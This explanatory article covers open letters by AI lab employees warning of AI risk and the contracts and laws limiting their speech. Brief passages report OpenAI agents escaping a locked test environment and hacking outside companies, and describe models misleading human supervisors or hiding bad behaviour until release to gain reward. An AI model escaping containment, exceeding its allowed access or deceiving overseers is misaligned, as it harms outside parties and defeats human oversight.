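# Open letters by AI lab employees warning of AI risk from inside knowledge

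## The companies, the signers and the letters

Between June 2024 and July 2026, current and former employees of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies published four open letters warning that the systems these companies build could cause grave harm. In the first, thirteen people asked AI companies to let staff speak about risks without punishment. In two more, later in 2024, employees backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols for the most expensive AI models. More than 1,300 people, including the chief executive of Anthropic, have signed the fourth, and they want the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development. In each case, a large part of the reason to listen to the signers is that they have seen things at work that outsiders have not.

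### Frontier companies and what outsiders can see

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general AI models of its time. A model is a program produced by training on very large amounts of data. A general model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, while older AI systems did one job each. The usual examples of frontier companies are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the group has no clear boundary. Elon Musk's company xAI had a signer in 2024, and the 2026 signers include a few people at Microsoft, Amazon and the startup Thinking Machines.

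OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that this means systems that could act on their own over long periods and do most of the jobs that people do. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo adopted in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). A system that outdid every living mathematician but couldn't do most paid work would arguably meet the looser definition and fail the economic one. The signers of the 2026 statement avoided the term AGI and wrote about automating AI research, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI.

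Much of what matters for safety happens before the public sees anything. Staff train a model and test whether it can, for instance, help someone plan a biological attack or break into a computer network. They add safeguards and test again. Then managers decide whether to release the model, hold it back or keep it for use inside the company. Most outsiders can't examine the model until it is released. They learn the test results mainly from the company's own reports, and they seldom learn the arguments behind its decisions. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first of the four letters, said that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about the capabilities and limits of their systems, the adequacy of their protective measures, and the level of risk for different kinds of harm. It said the companies had only weak obligations to share any of this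 with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several events from 2026 that show how much the public depends on the companies' own announcements. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. On June 4 it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The hacked companies might have noticed the break-ins and reported them, but nobody outside Anthropic could have measured the share of its code that Claude wrote, and an employee alarmed by the figure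 would have needed permission to mention it.

The gap has narrowed somewhat since the first letter came out. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires major AI companies to publish how they plan to limit catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the law also set up channels for reporting critical safety incidents and extended whistleblower protections to AI company employees. But each company still writes its own plan, and its staff are still the first to know if the company departs from it.

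### The four letters

| Date | Letter | Addressee | Signers | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 4, 2024 | Right to Warn letter | Advanced AI companies | 13 | Commit to four principles protecting staff who raise concerns about risk |
| August 22, 2024 | August letter | Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses of California's legislature | 2 | Pass SB 1047 into law |
| September 9, 2024 | September statement | Governor Newsom | About 113 to 120 | Enact SB 1047 |
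| July 28, 2026 | 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier" | The US government | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by August 2 | Support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development |

Sources differ on how many people signed the September statement. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) gave around 120. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives at least 113, and is also the source for the statement being addressed to Newsom. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) stayed open for signature after publication, so its total kept rising. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list on July 28, when it had 1,134 signatures, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 at the start of August.

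Eleven of the thirteen Right to Warn signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, so the letter's complaints about "AI companies" drew mostly on experience at OpenAI. Eight had already left their jobs. Of the five current employees, four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. Three well-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are listed separately as endorsers. Hinton, who had worked at Google until 2023, later signed the September statement.

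By 2026, the share of anonymous signers had fallen from almost half in June 2024 to just under a quarter, or 267 of the 1,134 in Akrolsmir's copy. That copy has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The named signers from OpenAI include its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Employees presumably find signing much less frightening when their superiors have already signed, and when the request goes to a government and doesn't accuse their employer.

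### The 2023 letters

Two earlier public appeals are easy to confuse with the employteams' letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Academics, entrepreneurs such as Musk and many members of the public signed it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it.

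People inside the labs, including their chief executives, were signing warnings well before 2024. The later letters depended more on where the signers worked. The pause letter relied on published research and on a public race between companies, so a reader could weigh it without knowing who employed the signers. The extinction statement relied on the signers' expertise, and a professor's name served as well as an engineer's. Without their signatures, the August letter would lose much of its force, because two men were explaining why they had stopped trusting their employer, and the Right to Warn letter would hardly make sense, because its subject is what employees may say.

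The other two letters depend less on their signers' inside knowledge. The September signers wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harm. Outsiders can judge whether testing is appropriate, but people who have run such tests know better whether it is feasible. The 2026 statement is closest to the 2023 appeals, both in its concern with slowing down and in the seniority of its signers. Its text asks only for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, whereas the pause letter asked for a pause. Some signers went further in personal comments published beside the statement, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The statement also opens by claiming that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The chief scientists of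 OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief science officer of Anthropic signed it, so the claim is first-hand testimony, though they also have an interest in how powerful their products appear.

### OpenAI in spring 2024

The three letters of 2024 grew largely out of events at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. Over the following months, several of the staff responsible for safety left.

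The Superalignment team was at the centre. OpenAI had set it up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Saunders told the Senate that the problem comes from the way developers train current models. Human supervisors reward a system when it appears to be doing the right thing, so a system clever enough to mislead them, or to hide bad behaviour until after its release, can still collect the reward.

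The team's two leaders left in mid-May 2024. Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike was its head of alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the company's explanation that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research and had begun doing so weeks earlier. Leike gave a different explanation, writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he also wrote of being at odds with OpenAI's leadership over its priorities. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quoted his complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power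 needed for its experiments. Saunders similarly told the Senate later that the leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Exodus*, named seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI within about six months, including Sutskever, Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo. OpenAI had fired two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. By late August, Fortune (2024) had added eight more departures, including that of John Schulman, another co-founder. These departures alone are weak evidence, since people leave jobs for many reasons and rival companies were hiring. Leike's departure is stronger evidence because he had led the work in question and publicly gave his reasons when he left. Many of those who left OpenAI stayed in the industry. The 2026 list includes Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor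 Markov as employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor.

### The signers

Eight signers recur in the history of the letters. Some had been inside an AI lab more recently than others when they first signed, which affected how much they could know about the models of that time.

Daniel Ziegler had been away longest. He worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021 and helped develop techniques later used in ChatGPT, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. In June 2024, his first-hand knowledge of OpenAI was about three years old and predated ChatGPT. He now works at Anthropic, on a team that tests the company's alignment methods for weaknesses, and he also signed the 2026 statement.

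Jacob Hilton, a mathematician by training, had also left OpenAI before the Right to Warn letter. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, his research there covered interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), scaling laws (which relate a model's performance to its size and training) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (the reward method that Saunders described). The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists him as a full-time researcher. Ramana Kumar, who had also left his job by June 2024, was a research engineer at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AI safety and on mathematical proof that software behaves as intended.

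Carroll Wainwright, a physicist and co-founder of the forecasting site Metaculus, joined OpenAI in September 2021, worked on its alignment team and left in June 2024, the month the letter was published. AIWI reports that he had lost much of his faith in the nonprofit board's ability to control OpenAI's commercial arm.

Neel Nanda, who previously worked at Anthropic, leads a team at Google DeepMind that tries to reverse-engineer the internal workings of models. He was a DeepMind employee when he signed in 2024 and again in 2026.

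Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and moved to Anthropic. He signed both the September statement and the 2026 one, but he is not among the named signers of the Right to Warn letter.

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI as a member of technical staff, later on the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. He signed the Right to Warn letter, wrote the August letter with Kokotajlo and testified to the Senate in September, seven months after leaving. He has since joined Anthropic too, which readers may want to bear in mind when he and others compare OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, although he had publicly criticised OpenAI well before AIWI recorded the move.

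Daniel Kokotajlo did more than anyone to bring about the letters. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on scenario planning, forecasting how AI might develop and what the company should do about it. He quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build AGI, and he now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts. The Associated Press named him and Ziegler as co-organisers of the Right to Warn letter. When he left OpenAI, he declined to sign its exit agreement, which included a promise never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He mentioned this in a comment on the web forum LessWrong on May 11, and reporters obtained the contract within a week.

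## The contracts and laws that limit what lab employees can say

Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI company in early 2024 ran a routine safety test and found that a new model, with a little prompting, would plan and carry out crippling cyberattacks. Her managers added safeguards that she thought anyone could get around, then released the model. Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a very similar case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, in which the company also publicly misstates its test results. Even then, they find it highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law.

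The engineer would have had few safe ways to tell anyone. Her employment contract barred her from sharing the result with outsiders. If she took it to a government office, no statute clearly stopped the company from firing her. If she resigned to speak more freely, the company could ask her to promise never to criticise it. At OpenAI, it could also threaten to cancel shares she had already earned if she refused.

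### What each agreement forbids

Tech companies commonly have new staff sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement or NDA. It forbids them to reveal the company's non-public information, such as test results, model designs and release plans, but does not cover opinions or public facts. Under this agreement alone, the engineer could have said in public that her employer was careless, but she could not have revealed the test that convinced her.

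Kokotajlo was in much the same position after he left OpenAI. In a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c, he explained that he had taken on no new obligations when he left but still had to keep the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. He could say that he had lost trust in the company but was much less free to describe what he had seen there.

How much a confidentiality agreement restrains people depends on its wording and on how nervous they are. One commenter in the same thread had signed OpenAI's agreements about three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and thought them perfectly reasonable. Another, going only on impressions from conversations, replied that full-time staff seemed far more constrained, and that people who aren't sure what an agreement covers tend to share almost nothing about the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*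 makes the similar point that an agreement can deter a whistleblower even when a court might well refuse to enforce it.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism that reveals no secret. Someone who has signed one can't safely repeat a complaint that has already appeared in a newspaper. Outsiders may also mistake a former employee's silence for a sign that nothing is wrong, especially if the agreement is secret.

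Departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or share-like units that vest, meaning that the employee earns them, over some years, so these employees stood to lose pay they had already earned. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread, a company that wants a promise from a departing employee usually offers extra severance pay for it, so someone who refuses loses only that bonus. The Vox report excerpted in AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) called OpenAI's provision severe and fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

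Leopold Aschenbrenner describes an offer closer to a typical severance deal. He says OpenAI fired him shortly before equity worth close to a million dollars would have vested, and offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, which he also refused to do.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's separation letter told people with vested units that to keep them, they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days", according to a Vox passage reproduced by the blogger Hasnain. People who sign a release of claims ordinarily give up the right to sue. OpenAI's version also included the promise of lifelong silence that Kokotajlo refused to make, and it required signers to keep the agreement itself secret. That secrecy helps explain why the terms lasted for years without a public complaint, since the people who had signed could not mention them. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter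 who broke the story, found that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign, though it allowed more time when they pressed for it.

Kokotajlo described his refusal on X in June 2024. He and his wife had thought hard about it, and he told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical. OpenAI accepted his decision and they parted ways. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) put the equity at nearly $2 million. On LessWrong, Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, was a bit scared of media attention, and didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

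In her first story, published on May 17, 2024, Piper reported that she had seen the agreement and added, in the passage Willison copied, "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." People who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars. Altman responded the next day in a post on X, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and he wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

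Piper's second story, on May 22, made that harder to accept. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and said that the team had caught it about a month before. But Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Piper also had an exit agreement with the old terms from as late as April 29, signed by the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Altman had signed incorporation documents that allowed the company to claw back equity. Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that Altman did know. That may be right, though a clause in a long founding document is easier to miss than a one-sentence threat in a letter to a departing colleague.

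Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, May 23, the company told former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). That covered people in Kokotajlo's position. OpenAI said it would drop the language from its exit papers and release former employees from their non-disparagement promises, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", so people who had obtained a matching promise from the company were still bound by theirs. Kwon apologised for the distress the terms had caused.

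After the message, OpenAI still had another way to put financial pressure on former employees. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff couldn't sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy units from employees. Piper reported that when some departing employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI raised the possibility of excluding them from these sales. On July 22 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to give up any power to punish critics by keeping them out of tender offers.

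The exit terms are better documented than most of what the letters allege. When Saunders and Kokotajlo repeated the charge in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the leaked papers already supported it, and Altman and Kwon had both admitted that the provision existed. OpenAI said only that it had never carried out the threat. That would have done little to reassure an employee deciding whether to sign, because the secrecy clause made it hard to find out what had happened to anyone else.

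### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Withdrawing the exit terms did not loosen the confidentiality agreements, which became the subject of a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments. On July 1, 2024, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, about a complaint they had recently filed. Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared the letter, and ABC News published the Associated Press report on it as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. LawAI attributes the complaint to people behind the Right to Warn letter, but the complainants have remained anonymous.

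Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, sets out four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
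- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees that they had a right to report violations.

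The main rule at issue is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR), which forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, so a company can break the rule without punishing anybody.

The complaint about whistleblower payments had a recent precedent. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, whose separation agreements had made some departing employees waive such payments. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The case shows that the rule already applied to private companies like OpenAI before the complaint, although a penalty of that size would have little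 effect on a company worth many billions.

The allegations came from one side's lawyers and may have concerned contracts that OpenAI had already changed. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* noted that the letter sometimes called the contracts "prior NDAs" and that it wasn't clear whether they were still in force. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told reporters that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency. Both accounts could be true if the policy was newer or more generous than the contracts.

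In a letter of August 1, Senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the updated agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how the company had answered each request. That record would have shown whether the alleged consent rule had ever stopped a report.

Even a complete victory for the complainants would have helped the engineer only partly, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication about securities violations. Reporting a dangerous test result might qualify if the company had deceived its investors about it, but would not if the company had described the danger honestly.

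### Whistleblower law in 2024

Most frontier companies are headquartered in California, and LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important whistleblower law for their staff. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports to a government agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Later employers can't retaliate for the report either. An employer who breaks the law can owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, in addition to other remedies.

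According to the text FindLaw publishes, these protections apply only when an employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that what she is reporting breaks a statute, rule or regulation. She doesn't have to be right about the law. If her company had lied about its safety tests, she might reasonably suspect fraud. If it had told the truth or said nothing, and released a dangerous model anyway, she would have had little basis for suspecting a violation, because in 2024 almost no law specified how safe an AI model had to be. The condition also applies to internal reports, so the statute did not protect her even if she only told her own manager about a danger that was legal.

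California did protect reports of unsafe working conditions even when no law had been broken. A notice on whistleblower rights from CSUSB, a state university campus in San Bernardino, includes such reports only when they concern the safety or health of employees. That would presumably cover a report about a faulty power supply in the company's server room, but not one about a model that could help a stranger attack a power grid.

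Federal law had no general whistleblower protection. Congress has instead written protections industry by industry, so that railway workers, for example, can report hazardous safety or security conditions. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Employees of private AI companies had no equivalent protection. State whistleblower laws mostly cover only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues name New York's as the exception, but it was little use to someone working in San Francisco. Courts in many states also let employees sue if their dismissal violates a clearly established public policy, and protecting public safety can count as one. However, LawAI points out that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a particular court will agree, so employees have to decide whether to speak without knowing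 if they're protected.

Trade secret law added a further risk. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much of what AI researchers handle every day fits this definition. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. In 2016, Congress added an exception to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions for people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They are not liable for that disclosure under federal or state trade secret law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that does. An employer that does neither can't collect punitive damages or legal fees from the employee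 if it later sues.

Like the Californian statute, the immunity requires a suspected violation of law. It did not protect the engineer if he or she sent details of a lawful but dangerous test to a government office, or gave them to a journalist under any circumstances. The immunity is also from trade secret law, and the text doesn't mention suits for breach of contract. The Right to Warn signers made the lack of protection for warnings about lawful but dangerous activity central to their case, and SB 53 and several federal bills have since tried to close this gap.

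### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. According to LawAI, if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the methods used to produce them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Keeping some of these secrets also protects the public. A detailed public account of how a model helped plan an attack could show others how to do it, and a foreign government that obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

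These arguments support confidentiality agreements and sending reports to officials who can handle them securely. They don't justify OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, which forbade even criticism based on public information. OpenAI dropped most of those terms but kept its confidentiality agreements.

Employees in 2024 did have some legal protection. They could take evidence of a crime to the authorities, and they could report suspected securities fraud to the SEC whatever their contracts said. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, let workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that would silence a genuine whistleblower.

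The Silenced No More Act also shows that legislators can let employees speak about one subject despite their contract and leave the rest of the contract in force. Saunders and Kokotajlo wanted a similarly limited exception for AI risk. In their August letter, they praised SB 1047 for letting companies redact sensitive information from published safety plans and for protecting only disclosures that employees made to government officials.

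## The Right to Warn letter's argument and its four demands

The Right to Warn letter asked AI companies to promise, without waiting for legislation, that employees could take confidential information to the public when every other way of raising a danger had failed. Saunders, Kokotajlo and eleven others made this request eleven weeks before Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to California's leaders, and it was more ambitious than what the two asked for in that later letter.

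The signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* began by affirming that AI could bring "unprecedented benefits". They then listed risks ranging from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction. They didn't argue for any of these risks, and instead cited companies, governments and researchers who had already acknowledged them. Their own argument was about who is able to warn the public. It has five premises:

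1. AI companies hold substantial information about risk that the public lacks.
2. They have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society, and not all of them will share it voluntarily.
3. They have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and special forms of corporate governance don't change this enough.
4. While government oversight is ineffective, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable.
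5. Confidentiality agreements, narrow whistleblower laws and fear of retaliation stop employees from doing so.

A reader who finds extinction far-fetched can still accept all five, since they apply equally to a biased hiring system. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* collects statements from several signers, including one from Hilton, who said he did not think the issues were specific to any one kind of harm.

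### Secret information and weak duties to share it

Companies test their models before anyone outside can use them, so they know things the public doesn't. But the signers gave no example of a hidden danger, which critics noticed immediately. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, found the charges thin and complained that such letters rarely connect general worry to particular products or decisions. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had expected to read about bias, misinformation and loss of control, and was baffled that the letter was about legal paperwork. In *The Open Letter*, he urged the signers to speak up anyway and accept the financial loss.

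Newton himself suggested that the signers' contracts may have forbidden them to say more. That may well be true, but people with nothing alarming to tell could offer the same explanation, and a reader can't distinguish the two cases. The case for a right to warn doesn't depend on the signers knowing an alarming secret, however. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, compared the right, according to AIWI, to fire alarms in schools, which are installed before there is a fire.

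The claim about weak duties was roughly accurate for June 2024. The Biden administration had set some reporting requirements for frontier developers, which LawAI says the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administered. But *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a July proposal for an early-warning system, found no clear government hub where companies could voluntarily report what AI models could do. It also recorded the companies' fear that recipients with poor security would leak their trade secrets. Some of the silence the signers complained of may therefore have been due more to an unprepared government than to reluctant companies. But the signers had claimed only that the companies could not "all be relied upon" to share, and one careless company would be enough to cause the harm they feared.

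### Money, boards and the employees' own stake

The signers distrusted "bespoke structures of corporate governance", which include OpenAI's. Its nonprofit board was supposed to make a profit-seeking subsidiary put the nonprofit's mission first. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to quit, and within days he was back and most of the board was leaving.

This is one failure at one company, and it may not have been a failure of safety oversight. The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal and found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", TIME reported. If the board simply made a bad decision, its defeat is weak evidence about whether it could have stopped a dangerous release. Companies also have a financial reason to avoid disasters, though it is probably weaker than it sounds, because the income from a release arrives soon and goes to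 the company, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

Fortune reported that Hilton and Kokotajlo later signed an open letter against OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, so they evidently saw some value in the nonprofit structure, even if they thought it inadequate.

The staff revolt of 2023 casts some doubt on the idea that employees can hold their company to account. Newton pointed out that the employees' equity stood to be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI behaved like an ordinary startup. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves, particularly when everyone at the company benefits from a model's release or a rise in the company's value. So employees partly share the incentive that the signers attributed to their employers. Still, a single employee can report a suppressed test result,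 so the signers didn't need to claim that most of their colleagues would.

With the right powers, outsiders could also hold companies to account. Bullock and Arnold list safety evaluations before release, third-party audits and reporting of harmful incidents, but add that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. They expect whistleblowers to stay useful even if these measures become mandatory. The securities industry is closely regulated, yet the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

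### What stops employees from speaking

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought the signers had misdescribed the labs. He wrote on X that people worried about AGI had "basically been free to care about it in public, since forever", and that lab leaders had supported them. The only rule, he said, was not to share confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only rule, since OpenAI's current staff did not talk in public as though they could express views like his.

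Even if Achiam was right, the freedom he described is of limited use to the public. The chief executives had already signed a statement in 2023 saying that advanced AI might be catastrophic, so people learn nothing new when an employee says the same. They would learn something new from an employee who said that the company cut short a particular safety test, but the confidentiality agreements covered that kind of statement.

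Contracts are only one reason people stay quiet. Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had signed OpenAI's exit agreement and said that the threat of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She listed confidentiality agreements among the biggest obstacles to criticism, along with the labs' informal power and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. A lab can lose interest in collaborating with a critic, for example, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. A promise not to retaliate would be difficult to enforce if a lab simply stopped responding to a critic.

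The signers' claim about the law also needs qualification. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, which may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities or shareholder fraud. That could include staff at Google. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post, writing as a securities litigator, argued that the act applies to OpenAI too, because the Supreme Court has extended it to employees of a public company's contractors. On this theory, concealing a security risk at OpenAI might also mean concealing it from Microsoft's shareholders. The argument is ingenious, but an employee who relied on it would be risking their career, and the commenter accepted that the act does not protect anyone who goes to the press. The signers called existing protections "insufficient",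 which seems fair.

### The four principles

The signers asked companies for voluntary commitments even though they did not trust all companies to share information voluntarily. Saunders responded to this tension in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, writing that the principles "point to where we want laws and company policies to go". He also thought that the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly keeping to them. This is easiest to check for contracts, because they can leak, as OpenAI's did.

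Saunders matched each principle to a type of information. He set apart trade secrets and other intellectual property, which would help a competitor copy the company's systems.

| Principle | Information that employees could use, on Saunders's reading | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| An anonymous reporting channel | Confidential information related to the concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation |
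| A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public or any of the bodies above |
| No retaliation for public disclosure after other processes fail | All confidential information related to the concern | The public |

**No ban on risk-related criticism.** A company would not make or enforce an agreement that prohibits "disparagement" or criticism over risk, or punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broader than cancelling and seems to cover excluding a critic from tender offers. Saunders still feared this exclusion in June 2024, after OpenAI had said it would not enforce his agreement, and told TIME he might lose access to equity worth millions of dollars by giving an interview.

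The principle protects only criticism about risk, but Saunders defined a risk-related concern as any argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. Whistleblower laws tend to be stricter. Illinois, for example, protects employees who believe in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger", according to LawAI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that this standard may be hard to meet when experts disagree about the size and timing of AI risks. It mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Saunders's definition is looser than both standards, which matters mainly when employees disclose trade secrets rather than opinions.

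**An anonymous reporting channel.** The signers wanted a "verifiably anonymous" process, which presumably means that employees could check that the company can't identify them. Reports would go to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wanted all of them to receive a report at the same time, so that executives could not suppress it. The independent organisation would have to protect the company's secrets, but it should be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

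Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI shows why anonymity might matter even when an employee writes to the board. He says that after a serious incident he sent the board a memo about weak security, and that HR gave him a formal warning for it. He says OpenAI later told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. This is his account, and Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after he gave it.

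In 2024, a regulator was the hardest recipient to provide for employees' concerns because the United States had none dedicated to frontier AI. Saunders suggested using an existing agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, where a concern fell within its work, alongside a government body with technical expertise but no regulatory power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act lets people report violations of the act to a market surveillance authority.

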